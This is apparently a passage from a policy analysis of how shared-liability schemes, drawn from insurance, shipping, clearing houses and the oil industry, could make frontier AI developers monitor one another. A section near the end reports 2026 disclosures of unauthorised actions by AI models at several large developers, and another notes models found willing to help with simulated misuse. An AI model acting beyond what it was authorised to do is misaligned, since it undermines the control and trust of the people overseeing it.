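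In March 2017 a Pennsylvania judge ordered the liquidation of Penn Treaty, which sold insurance for long-term care such as nursing homes. KFF Health News' *Why One Insurer's Collapse Could Whack Insurers, Policyholders Across the Country* reported that Penn Treaty faced almost $4 billion in claims and had about $700 million in assets. The Wall Street Journal put the assessments on other insurers at an estimated $2.58 billion, close to the record of $2.9 billion for the Californian life insurer Executive Life.

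State rules classed long-term care cover as health insurance, so health insurers paid most of the bill. Anthem expected to pay $253.8 million and Aetna $231 million, about 10% and 9% of the estimated total. Yet Joseph Belth, a retired professor of insurance, told KFF Health News that virtually none of the big health insurers had ever sold the product. Life insurers had sold most of it, according to NAIC (2019). So the companies with the largest bills were not the ones best able to judge whether Penn Treaty's prices made sense.

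They also had little power over it. State regulators supervise insurers, and under the model law an association can intervene in court only when an insurer is already impaired or insolvent. In Penn Treaty's case, regulators knew about the danger early, but the legal process took eight years. Better monitoring by other insurers would not have helped much, because nobody could act quickly on what was already known. Peers in an AI group would need a way to stop a dangerous project faster than a lawsuit would.

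The insurers didn't bear the whole cost either. Anthem told investors that it would largely recover its payments through surcharges on customers and credits against state taxes. The Los Angeles Times (2019) described a Californian whose insurer, CNA, added about $17, or roughly 2%, to her quarterly premium of $838.75. Surcharges at least fall on the industry's customers, while tax credits shift the cost to the public.

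### How insurers changed the formula

Aetna and another large health insurer, UnitedHealth, challenged the assessments, arguing that long-term care insurance was more like life insurance. In December 2017 the NAIC changed its model law so that life and health insurers would each pay half the cost of any future failure of a long-term care insurer. Health maintenance organisations (HMOs), which provide care through their own networks of doctors and hospitals, would help pay the health insurers' half.

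NAIC's *Project History* (2017) records that the life insurers' trade association and some large health insurers proposed the equal split as a compromise. Kaiser Permanente, which runs HMOs, wanted each insurer to pay in proportion to the long-term care premiums it had written. Opponents of including HMOs said that HMOs should not have to pay for "a line of business they do not write". Kaiser was still objecting when the proposal reached its last committee, which made no changes. By April 2019, 21 states had adopted the new rules.

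Kaiser's formula is appealing because it would charge the companies that chose to enter a risky business, but the regulators worried that those companies could not afford to pay for each other. Suppose D caused its $350 billion catastrophe with a protein-design model, and C was the only other developer that sold one. If the group charged only developers of such models, C would owe the whole $330 billion residual but could pay only $40 billion. The victims would bear the other $290 billion, and A would have no financial reason to watch either firm. A formula that follows the source of the risk more closely can therefore leave too few members to pay.

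The regulators also feared that large insurance groups would move customers into their HMOs to avoid assessments if the HMOs remained exempt. AI developers could similarly move a dangerous product into a category the formula doesn't count. Broad membership makes this harder, but it also means some firms will pay for risks they had no part in.

### Did guaranty funds make insurers take more risk?

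States created their guaranty funds for property and liability insurers at different times between 1969 and 1982, which makes it easier to separate the funds' effect from national trends. *Guaranty Funds and Risktaking* (Mayers, Lee and Smith, 1996) compared insurers' investments before and after each state passed its law. The investments became riskier, but the increase was statistically significant only for stock insurers, which are owned by investors.

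Mutual insurers showed no significant increase, plausibly because a mutual's owners are also the people whose claims might go unpaid, while investors keep the profit if a gamble succeeds. This gives some support to Trout's preference for a mutual, although a result that isn't significant doesn't prove that mutuals took no extra risk. The finding also concerns how a mutual invests its own money, whereas Trout's mutual would mainly have to control its members' behaviour.

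Guaranty funds also make it easier for a struggling insurer to raise cash by selling more policies, since customers have less reason to care whether it survives. Bohn and Hall describe this as a way to borrow with little capital-market discipline, and found excessive premium growth among property insurers in the years before they failed. According to NBER's *State Guaranty Funds Encourage Insurers to Take Excessive Risks* (1997), more than a third of failed insurers had increased their premiums by over 50% in their last two years. Fast growth can also cause a failure, so this figure alone doesn't show that the funds were to blame. But an insurer that sells more policies to raise cash looks a lot like a developer that cuts its safety tests to avoid running out of money.

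Both findings are evidence that having to share losses does not automatically make firms restrain each other. But they probably overstate the danger for AI. Before guaranty funds existed, policyholders who worried about an insurer could choose a safer one. The funds gave them less reason to do so, which weakened the pressure on insurers to be careful. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would not be choosing between developers, so promising to compensate them would remove much less of the existing pressure on developers to be safe.

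### Shipowners' clubs

Shipowners insure their liability for injuries, pollution and damaged property through mutual insurers called protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs. Twelve clubs, covering about 90% of the world's large commercial ships, belong to the International Group of P&I Clubs and share their biggest claims. According to West P&I's *Group Reinsurance Rates 2026/27*, a club pays the first $10 million of any claim itself, and the twelve clubs share the next $90 million. The group buys reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, from outside companies to cover amounts above $100 million.

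The shared layer has two parts. Each club's contribution to the part of a claim between $10 million and $50 million depends on its members' tonnage, the premiums it collects and its claims record, according to the American Club, one of the twelve. For the part between $50 million and $100 million, the club that brings the claim pays 7.5% of the cost itself.

Suppose the three parts of the formula counted equally, and a club had 20% of the group's tonnage, 20% of its premiums and 30% of its past claims. It would pay 23.3% of what the group shares in the lower part. On another club's $50 million claim, it would contribute $9.3 million, instead of the $8 million it would owe by tonnage or premiums alone. A club with the same tonnage and premiums but only 10% of past claims would contribute $6.7 million. Under the formula, a club therefore pays more if it is larger or has a worse claims record.

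Past claims reflect luck as well as care, and luck matters more for a small club. Lloyd's List's *$750m pool deficit is spectre at renewal round feast* reported that the shared claims were heading for a record deficit, at a time when clubs had notified the group of 16 such claims. If a club with 5% of the ships is as careful as the others, it has a 44% chance of causing none of the 16 claims and a 19% chance of causing at least two. The formula would rate the club as much safer than it is in the first case and much more dangerous in the second.

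An AI group would have to count near misses instead of catastrophes, which would give developers a reason to hide them. Charging developers for incidents that outsiders discover, but not for those they report promptly, would partly address this.

The clubs do their own monitoring. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) describes how they inspect ships, set standards for crew training, and can charge careless owners more or refuse to insure them. No club has to inspect the ships of another club's members. Each has a good reason to inspect its own members' ships, because it pays the first $10 million of every claim, which covers the entire cost of most accidents.

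For a $100 million claim, the club responsible pays the first $10 million and another $3.75 million from the upper part of the shared layer, plus its normal contribution to the rest. It therefore pays much less than the total damage. This may not matter much in shipping, because a tired crew or a badly maintained engine can cause small accidents or large ones, so a club that tries to prevent small claims will also prevent some large ones. AI developers can expect the same benefit only if the precautions that stop everyday harms also stop catastrophes. Checking that a chatbot gives accurate medical advice, for example, does little to stop someone from stealing the model.

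In March 2024 a container ship destroyed the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. Shared claims reached a record that year, and the clubs' combined underwriting result went from a profit to a loss of $354.7 million, according to the ship insurance broker Georg Duncker (2026). The clubs spent about $1.09 on claims and expenses for every dollar of premiums, but they earned $642.5 million from investments, which more than covered the loss. The group then had to pay more for reinsurance. Because the cost went up for every category of ship (West P&I, *Group Reinsurance Rates 2025/26*), careful shipowners also helped pay for the Baltimore accident.

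Those shipowners probably couldn't have done anything about it. The broker Lockton has complained that the group seems less willing than before to tell members the number and size of shared claims. A shipowner who doesn't know which kinds of accidents are raising the bill can't press the clubs to prevent them. An AI group could have the same problem if its managers kept incidents confidential to protect members' reputations.

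### Copying the clubs for AI

Afroze proposes pools modelled on the clubs for three industries that use AI agents: finance, healthcare and recruitment. Developers of these systems and companies that use them would have to join if they were large enough, as would be the case for a company that used AI to make more than 10,000 employment decisions a year. Contributions would depend on how many people a member's systems affect and on safety practices such as regular audits. Each pool would pay claims up to $50 million itself, share the next $450 million with the other pools, and buy reinsurance for anything larger.

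Basing charges on members' care as well as their activity would correct a weakness in Friedman's formula. Afroze would also let a pool recover its money from a member that had concealed a known flaw or ignored a safety rule. That would keep a solvent member from being careless because the pool would pay, but it would do little to deter a developer like D, which would already have lost everything.

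The proposal fits harms such as biased hiring better than it fits catastrophes. Hiring systems make many decisions, so a pool could compare members' error rates and adjust their contributions. The shipping clubs can share a single claim up to roughly $8 billion, a limit that took a worldwide industry more than a century to reach. D's $350 billion catastrophe would be more than forty times that limit.

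### Clearing houses

Banks and investment funds trade derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of electricity. A clearing house stands between the two sides of a trade and pays if either side can't. It requires collateral from each member. If a member defaults and its collateral doesn't cover the loss, the other members share the rest of the loss. In September 2018 a single trader defaulted at Nasdaq Clearing in Sweden, and the other members had to share a loss of €107 million.

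Members rely on the clearing house for monitoring. It can see every position it guarantees and ask for more collateral as a position becomes riskier. At Nasdaq, the collateral fell short even though the clearing house could see the trader's positions there. An AI group would start with much less information, since no institution automatically sees what every developer is training.

Clearing houses usually divide losses according to each member's net risk, the risk left after its opposing trades cancel out. Kubitza, Pelizzon and Getmansky Sherman (2024), in *Loss Sharing in Central Clearinghouses*, modelled who gains from this rule. A large dealer buys from some customers and sells to others, so it trades a great deal but has little net risk. A pension fund that only wants protection against falling interest rates trades less, but its trades are all in the same direction, so none of their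 risk cancels out. In their model, the rule favours the dealer, and the fund may even face more risk than it would if it traded without a clearing house.

Suppose a dealer buys €100 billion of a contract and sells €95 billion, while a pension fund buys €10 billion. The dealer accounts for 95% of their combined trading, but its net position is only €5 billion. If the two shared Nasdaq's €107 million loss by net position, the dealer would pay €36 million and the fund €71 million. By total trading, the dealer would pay €102 million and the fund €5 million.

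A clearing house could use a weighted average of the two measures. With equal weights, the dealer in this example would pay €97 million and the fund €10 million. Kubitza and colleagues show that the right weights would let dealers and funds benefit equally. Changing the weights would change who pays the loss, but not the total.

They suggest that clearing houses may prefer the usual rule because it is more profitable. In their model, when clearing doesn't reduce overall risk much, the clearing house makes the most profit by attracting only dealers and charging them higher fees. Four for-profit companies clear almost all interest-rate and credit derivatives in dollars and euros. Regulators require members to share losses but leave the formula to the clearing house. This is a good reason for legislators to set an AI group's formula themselves, or at least to keep its largest members from choosing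 it.

The dealer's low share is at least partly justified, because a balanced set of trades is less dangerous to the clearing house than one that bets in a single direction. A large AI developer might likewise argue that its safety research offsets some of the risk from its models. But nobody can say how large that offset is, whereas two opposite trades cancel almost exactly. The group would need evidence that the research had made the developer's own models safer before lowering the developer's share.

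Clearing houses, unlike guaranty associations, collect money in advance. Members pay into a default fund, and the clearing house may ask for more if the fund runs out. *To Share or Not to Share?*, a Bank of Canada paper, finds that the degree of loss sharing affects how likely members are to pay when asked for more. Kubitza and colleagues cite research by Wang and others suggesting that advance payments give members better incentives to manage risk than collateral does, if covering losses afterwards is costly. An AI group could require deposits for the same reasons. But if each of the four developers deposited 5% of its assets, the fund would hold only $23 billion, so most of the money for a catastrophe would still have to be collected afterwards.

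### The oil companies' containment system

On 20 April 2010 a blowout at BP's Macondo well destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. BP capped the well on 15 July. Six days later, Chevron, ConocoPhillips, ExxonMobil and Shell announced that they would build equipment to contain any future blowout in the Gulf. Maritime Professional's *Oil Majors to Invest $1B in GOM Oil Containment System* (2010) reported that they had committed $1 billion for the initial costs, an average of $250 million each. The four also agreed to cover any further costs, according to Claims Journal's *Big Oil Companies Plan $1 Billion Gulf Containment Project* (2010).

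This fits Olson's theory fairly closely. A few large companies didn't wait for the smaller ones to agree before paying for something that would protect the whole industry, but the smaller ones would have to pay to use it. The large companies set up a non-profit organisation, the Marine Well Containment Company, and invited others to join. According to a presentation at Louisiana State University, members would pay a pro rata share of the development and operating costs, while non-members would pay separate fees based on how much they drilled in the Gulf.

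The company had an interim system ready in February 2011. By April it had ten members, including BP, which also supplied equipment. The company's chief executive told Congress that these members accounted for about 70% of the deepwater wells drilled in the Gulf from 2007 to 2009 (Massey, 2011, *Testimony on "Gulf of Mexico"*). Members had full access, and any other operator could buy access for one well at a time, so a small firm that drilled occasionally did not have to pay for a share of the whole system.

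Regulation gave companies a strong reason to pay, because an operator that refused to contribute to any containment system would have had trouble getting permission to drill. The system met the government's requirements for containing a blowout, and Massey said companies relying on it had received new drilling permits. This link between containment and permits resembles the one between nuclear inspections and insurance. Operators could also turn to a separate cooperative, the Helix Well Containment Group, which limited how much the large companies could charge.

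An AI group could use the same approach for a tool that detects dangerous behaviour. If A built the $0.8 billion tool described earlier, and the law required developers to run it before every major release, A could charge for each use. A fee of $10 million on 40 releases a year would recover half the cost. D would pay a small fraction of the cost of building its own. But A would also learn when its rivals planned to release their models, so a separate organisation should run the tool.

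However, the oil companies paid for accident response, not monitoring. The arrangement gave ExxonMobil's engineers no right to inspect Shell's wells. Congressman Edward Markey called the plan a positive step but said that the companies also needed to invest in preventing blowouts.

A good containment system might reduce the members' interest in prevention. Suppose emergency measures could halve the damage from D's catastrophe, from $350 billion to $175 billion. A's bill would fall from $208 billion to $98 billion, and a one-point cut in D's risk would be worth only $0.98 billion a year to A, so A would no longer pay for the $1.5 billion inspection programme alone. The programme would still be worth buying because it would prevent $1.75 billion of expected harm a year, but the group would need to agree on how to pay for it.

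### When large members pay less

A rule that lowers A's bill also lowers what A will spend to keep D safe. The table compares five ways to charge A for D's $330 billion residual, based on features of these arrangements.

| How the group charges A | Cost to A if D fails | Yearly value to A of making D one point safer |
|---|---|---|
| By assessment weight, with no cap | $208 billion | $2.08 billion |
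| One-third by past losses and the rest by assessment weight | $172 billion | $1.72 billion |
| By assessment weight, up to 2% of revenue a year | About $50 billion | $0.50 billion |
| By assessment weight, with 80% recovered from customers and taxpayers | $42 billion | $0.42 billion |
| Only a deposit of 5% of its assets | $15 billion | $0.15 billion |

A would pay for the $1.5 billion inspection programme only under the first two rules. The second rule assumes that A caused 30% of the other members' past losses, B 50% and C 20%. That rule would save A $36 billion, but B and C could pay only about half of what it shifted to them, so victims would not receive the rest.

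Assuming A, B and C have a combined revenue of $200 billion a year, they would pay $4 billion a year under the 2% cap, and the victims would wait more than eighty years for all their money. The cap lowers A's cost so much because, at 5% interest, a payment decades away is worth very little today. A cap designed to protect insurers from an occasional bad year would therefore remove most of an AI developer's reason to monitor. Legislators who want a cap could let members borrow to pay victims immediately and repay the loan with interest. A would then face nearly the full cost, but over a manageable period.

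Large members got relief under two of the four arrangements. The NAIC's equal split roughly halved what health insurers would owe for another failure like Penn Treaty's, and net loss sharing favours the biggest derivatives dealers. The shipping formula gives a large club a discount only for a good claims record. The four oil companies paid first, but their rules required later members to share the cost.

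It is hard to show that monitoring weakened in either case, because insurers and dealers had mostly left it to regulators and clearing houses. The NAIC's change may even have improved monitoring, because life insurers now have to pay half the bill when a long-term care insurer fails. They wrote most of the long-term care policies, so they should be better than health insurers at recognising a company that charges too little for them. Moving costs off the largest members does less harm when the firms that take them on understand the danger and can afford to pay.

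Moving costs to taxpayers looks worse. *The Role of Monitoring in Reducing the Moral Hazard Problem* (Brewer, Mondschean and Strahan, 1996) compared life insurers in states where taxpayers bore the cost of failures with those in states where they didn't. Where taxpayers didn't pay, insurers' portfolios had lower overall stock-market risk. These insurers held more risky assets, but they also held more capital to absorb losses. The evidence is only suggestive, because states differ in other ways and the comparison doesn't show who was restraining the insurers. But it fits the idea that companies watch each other more closely when they can't pass the costs to the public. An AI statute should therefore not let developers deduct their assessments from their taxes.

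## What frontier AI developers have done so far

As of December 2026, no group of AI developers appears to have agreed to pay for each other's catastrophes, as shipowners do through their clubs, and no legislature appears to have required it. Trout and colleagues discuss a mutual for frontier developers and a residual liability scheme as possible future arrangements. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI helped write the paper, but this doesn't mean the companies endorse it.

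The closest legal proposal would share liability along a supply chain instead of among rivals. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for American states, would make the developer of a defective model and the companies that distribute or deploy it jointly and severally liable for harm that their own conduct helped to cause. Google would owe nothing if an OpenAI model caused a catastrophe in which Google had no part. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, might have to pay. The bill would therefore give Microsoft a reason to inspect the models it sells, but not other models.

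Ordinary insurance covers very little of the risk. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reported that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it, but the reinsurer Munich Re offers at most $50 million for errors by AI models. According to an earlier Financial Times story, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for new AI risks, less than 0.1% of the $350 billion catastrophe in the four-firm example. Liberal.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη πιέζει τους τεχνολογικούς κολοσσούς να «οχυρωθούν»* reported that OpenAI had also discussed setting up a captive insurer, as Trout expected the largest developers to do.

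Before it listed its shares in November 2026, Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The National Law Review quotes the warning in *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Some industry officials want the American government to provide a backstop.

### Which developers would be large

Under Friedman's formula, a developer's share of an assessment might depend on its compute, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. Developers don't publish comparable figures for compute or model size, and the biggest technology companies report AI revenue together with their other revenue. The table therefore uses total revenue to estimate shares. It compares models mainly by their scores on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

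| Developer | Revenue | Position of its models in September 2026 | Likely assessment share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | About $400 billion (2025) | Announced a new flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access | 40% by total revenue, less by AI revenue |
| Microsoft | About $280 billion (year to June 2025) | Relies heavily on other developers' models | 28% by total revenue, less by AI revenue |
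| Meta | About $200 billion (2025) | Behind the leaders | 20% by total revenue, less by AI revenue |
| Anthropic | $17 billion (third quarter of 2026) | First at the end of the month | 7% by total revenue, much more by AI revenue |
| OpenAI | $10 billion (third quarter of 2026, unconfirmed) | Tied for first early in the month | 4% by total revenue, much more by AI revenue |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | No confirmed separate figure | Behind the leaders | Small |
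| Mistral (France) | No confirmed figure | Behind the leaders | Under 1%, if the law reached it |
| Xiaomi (China) | About $50 billion (2024), mostly from phones and other devices | Behind the leaders, but ahead of other downloadable models by its own account | None, unless the law reached it |

The percentages assume that the first five companies pay everything, and that OpenAI's and Anthropic's annual revenue will be four times their third-quarter revenue. Anthropic's figure comes from a filing with the American securities regulator, described in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). OpenAI's comes from one unnamed person quoted in The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

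No company dominates the industry as firm A did in the four-firm example. Alphabet would have 40% of the weight by total revenue, compared with A's 60%. If the formula counted only AI revenue, Anthropic and OpenAI would move much closer to the top. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments of the general-purpose models that other AI products run on, so a few firms would probably share most of the weight.

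The following example weakens the case for expecting one rich member to do the monitoring. Suppose Anthropic caused a $350 billion catastrophe and could pay $100 billion of it, roughly what it raised from investors in November. If the other four developers split the remainder in proportion to total revenue, Alphabet would owe about $109 billion, Microsoft $76 billion, Meta $54 billion and OpenAI $11 billion. Cutting Anthropic's yearly risk by one percentage point would then be worth $1.09 billion a year to Alphabet and $2.5 billion to the four together. If an inspection programme achieved that cut for $1.5 billion a year, Alphabet would not pay for it alone, but all four would gain by splitting the bill in proportion to what each would owe.

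If the firms could buy monitoring in small amounts, Alphabet would still be the only one to pay. Under the formula used earlier for D, it would spend $0.47 billion a year, about 38% of the amount that would be best for the group. A's spending on D came to about two-thirds of the best amount. Olson's prediction about who pays would hold, but the public would get less protection.

Anthropic finished September as the capability leader, with about a sixth of Alphabet's revenue. It had been tied with OpenAI at the start of the month, when its Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the same score. Customers also switched quickly. *From Bad To Worse* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a repost that relies on the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's share of business spending on OpenAI and Anthropic models rose from about 20% in January to nearly 60% after GPT-6 appeared, then fell back to the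 mid-30s.

A formula that averages several years of revenue, like the one insurers' guaranty associations use, would badly understate the current size of a company growing this fast. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) puts Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $4.59 billion, nearly twelve times its 2024 revenue. Its average for the three years to 2025 was below $2 billion, less than a thirtieth of what it now earns in a year. A group of AI developers would need to update its members' weights at least annually, even though this would let a developer lower its bill by shrinking after a rival's catastrophe.

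Even current revenue is disputed. In September 2026, reports put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $70 billion. According to Freedom Bunker, the real figure was about $50 billion, and the higher one included the gross revenue of OpenAI's partners. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic alone had to split D's $330 billion residual in proportion to revenue, with Anthropic at $68 billion a year. OpenAI would owe $167 billion under the first figure and $140 billion under the second. The statute would have to define revenue precisely and require an audit.

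### What a developer could actually pay

A company's stock market value is a poor guide to how much victims could collect from it. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported that Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion on its first day of trading. Anthropic might be able to pay about $100 billion quickly, but its owners have far more than that to lose, which should make them more careful than its cash alone would suggest. However, much of the company's value would disappear after a catastrophe, and it could sell new shares to compensate victims only if investors still expected it to make profits.

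Suppliers might also compete with victims for a bankrupt developer's assets. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. Suppose it went bankrupt with $100 billion in assets, owing victims $350 billion and suppliers $200 billion for broken contracts. If the law ranked both groups' claims equally, victims would receive about $64 billion, and the other developers would have to cover $36 billion more than if victims had received the full $100 billion. Google, one of those suppliers, could receive money from the bankruptcy while paying an assessment to the victims. Legislators could prevent this by ranking victims ahead of suppliers.

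### Who has paid for monitoring

The clearest case of developers paying to inspect each other came in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. They published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one set of tests for factual errors.

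Each company therefore found something its rival might want to fix. But the exercise fits a fair exchange between equals better than it fits Olson's theory. Both companies supplied staff and gained publicity and new test methods, while Google, which has far more money than either, took no part. The exercise also covered only models that customers could already use, whereas a shared-liability group would most need to inspect unreleased ones.

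The Frontier Model Forum is the closest that frontier AI developers have come to a standing arrangement. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the non-profit in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its members fund it, and it helps them develop safety practices and share information about threats. In 2023 the founders and several philanthropists also contributed just over $10 million to a fund for safety research, which is less than 1% of the inspection programme's annual cost of $1.5 billion. The forum doesn't inspect its members, and there is no public breakdown of their contributions, so it is unclear whether the largest pay more than their share.

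In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before their release. It would be modelled on the body through which the securities industry regulates brokers. He thought its funding would have to be substantial and come mostly from the AI industry. By mid-September OpenAI was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*.

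Alphabet's head of AI research has suggested this organisation, and Alphabet would pay the most if members were charged by total revenue. That is at least consistent with Olson, but the suggestion doesn't commit Alphabet to spending anything, and the companies haven't agreed on how to divide the cost. Compulsory fees, like INPO's dues, would also be weak evidence of what each company would have contributed voluntarily.

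The pledges of September 2026 concern a different kind of monitoring. In an essay on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and Anthropic committed to hosting outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI intends to place the evaluators inside its development teams to watch for safety problems.

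Anthropic and OpenAI offered to let outsiders inspect them. Neither offered to spend money on making a rival safer, so the pledges don't test the exploitation hypothesis. They may still be more useful than peer inspections, because models of shared liability predict that a group will hardly monitor its largest member, and these pledges come from two of the most capable developers. OpenAI's quick reply suggests that one developer's openness can make it easier for another to follow.

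An evaluator whom the developer can dismiss, and who may speak only to the developer, is little more than a consultant. At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, engineers on every shift saw what INPO's visiting inspectors had missed, but the reactors stopped only after the engineers went to the regulator. Evaluators inside AI companies would also need a way to report to a regulator. InfoCom describes two proposals in Congress that might provide one. The first would require developers to submit new models to independent evaluators, and the second would let the commerce secretary test models before release.

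Developers already have a lot to lose from each other's accidents, so the lack of shared liability only partly explains why they spend little on each other's safety. If a rival's catastrophe led governments to restrict the whole industry and Anthropic's shares fell by a quarter, its owners would lose $500 billion. Cutting the yearly risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would then be worth $5 billion a year to them, more than three times the cost of the inspection programme.

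Anthropic has not announced anything on that scale. Perhaps its executives think a catastrophe is much less likely than these figures imply, or don't expect the damage to spread. Rivals might also refuse to let Anthropic's inspectors in. A statute could compel access, but a larger assessment wouldn't help if developers ignored it for the same reason nuclear operators did little before Three Mile Island.

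### How much risk each developer accepts

Some developers' safety policies make their precautions depend on what their competitors do. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its rivals. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would announce the change and keep its own protections stronger than the other developer's.

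Anthropic's clause depends on how close its competitors are, so even a careful competitor could remove Anthropic's reason to pause by catching up. Similarly, the leader in some AI race models takes more care when it has a longer lead. OpenAI's clause depends on how carelessly a competitor behaves, so a reckless competitor that is behind could lower OpenAI's standards without catching up.

Such clauses also give monitoring a benefit that the earlier calculations left out. If trustworthy inspectors could confirm that every major developer had adequate safeguards, OpenAI would have no grounds to relax its own. This information would be less useful to Anthropic, which would also need to know that its rivals were willing to pause. Each company might wait for the others to stop first, so a shared-liability group would have to arrange for them to pause together.

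Wealthier AI developers don't consistently get better independent safety ratings. In its AI Safety Index of December 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers it assessed grades in the D range. Meta scored much worse than Anthropic and OpenAI, though its revenue is nearly twice their combined total. The leading companies scored best, which fits the worry that laggards are less careful. But the scores depend partly on whether companies publish their policies and test results, so a secretive company could score badly even if it took considerable care.

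The pauses of 2026 are better evidence because they slowed the companies down. In August, OpenAI announced it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September it paused other work on its most capable models and, as Reuters reported, shelved a release planned for October. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Meta delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. So a leading company, one level with it and one that was behind all accepted some delay.

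But most of these companies were responding to problems in their own systems, and they soon resumed competing. OpenAI had released a newer model, GPT-6.2, by the end of November. A company that is willing to fix a known fault of its own may still be unwilling to wait for a rival to fix one. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, took roughly this position in September, when he pointed to Meta's own delay and implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

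Amodei's call for a slowdown won support from Altman, Hassabis and xAI's Elon Musk. Some of the opposition came from smaller or slower competitors. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" and argued that their safety proposals could protect their lead. D had the same suspicion about A's compulsory audit. But xAI was also behind, so rank alone doesn't explain who supported a slowdown.

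The leaders could answer Gomez by offering to pay for smaller developers' tests, as A could answer D. The Straits Times' report mentions industry funding but no such offer.

Debts and contracts may affect a developer's choices more than its rank does. On the day Anthropic listed its shares, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). But the company's spending commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. OpenAI plans to spend about $750 billion on computing through the end of the decade, according to Freedom Bunker. That equals about fifteen years of revenue at its November rate.

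The opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* (Common Dreams) argues that such commitments create a powerful incentive against any pause. It cites reports on a draft of Anthropic's filing, which listed at least $518 billion of commitments and described about 80% of them as non-cancellable. The argument is plausible, although a developer that stops training a new model can keep selling its old ones. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta could more easily survive a long pause because most of their income comes from other businesses. If the argument is right, Anthropic and OpenAI may lead in capability but have some of the same reasons to gamble as a laggard short of cash.

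The same article quotes Amodei as putting the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. His estimate concerns the whole technology, and he might believe that Anthropic's work lowers the figure, so the estimate doesn't mean that Anthropic has an unusually large risk appetite. An executive who never gives an estimate may be accepting more risk.

### Incidents as evidence of carelessness

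Disclosures in 2026 revealed unauthorised actions by AI models at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. A company joins this list only if its models can do something notable, somebody notices and somebody tells the public, so the fact that all four companies are large doesn't show that the richest developers are the most careless.

Suppose a careful developer runs a million tests, its model does something unauthorised once in every 200,000, and it reports all five cases. A careless developer runs 100,000 tests, its model does something unauthorised once in every 25,000, and it reports one of the four cases. The careful developer's model misbehaves one-eighth as often, but the developer has five times as many incidents on the public record, so an assessment formula that counted reported incidents would charge it more.

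Differences in capability also distort the comparison. A weak model can't break into a computer system, however careless its developer is. As the model improves, incidents may become more frequent even if the developer takes better precautions. A fairer comparison would have the same evaluators give each developer's model the same tasks and count failures per attempt. It would also have to include small developers, which may be missing from the list only because they test or disclose less.

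The incidents show that money and safety staff have not been enough to keep large developers' models under control, which strengthens the case for outside inspection of a group's richest members.

### Antitrust law and trade secrets

Antitrust law may limit how freely developers can police each other. InfoCom reports lawyers' warnings that coordination among the big laboratories could count as restricting output, which would violate American antitrust rules. Amodei suggested that the government consider an exemption for safety cooperation. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, thought the companies didn't need one and said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already been cooperating for several weeks.

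They may both be right about different activities. Exchanging test results does not obviously restrict anything, but when two developers agree to delay their next models, they reduce what customers can buy, even if they have good reasons. The most useful thing a peer can do is persuade a dangerous rival to stop, so Friedman's exemption would have to cover some delays. A narrower exemption could let peers recommend a delay but leave the decision to a public body. This would also give Cohere some protection against rules written by its largest competitors.

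Trade secrets make inspection difficult even where it is legal. Trout and colleagues point out that investigating an AI failure can require extensive access to the underlying model, which worries developers for reasons of secrecy and security. An inspector from Google who learned how Anthropic trains its models would return to Google with that knowledge. Independent evaluators avoid part of this problem, but the best ones may work for several developers or hope for a job at one. The group would need rules about whom they can work for afterwards.

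The government could also help by sharing summary scores from classified tests, such as a score for how much a model would help someone build a biological weapon. Trout and colleagues suggest giving these scores to insurers, but other developers could use them too. They would know that D's model was dangerous without learning how it worked, though they would still have to trust the government's tests.

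### Foreign developers

An American shared-liability group would leave some competitors outside. Xiaomi and several other Chinese companies release models that anyone can download, and a company with no assets in the United States could ignore an American assessment. If outsiders caused half the risk, members that halved their own risk would reduce the total by only a quarter. An outsider's carelessness could also trigger the clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards, even if every member behaved well.

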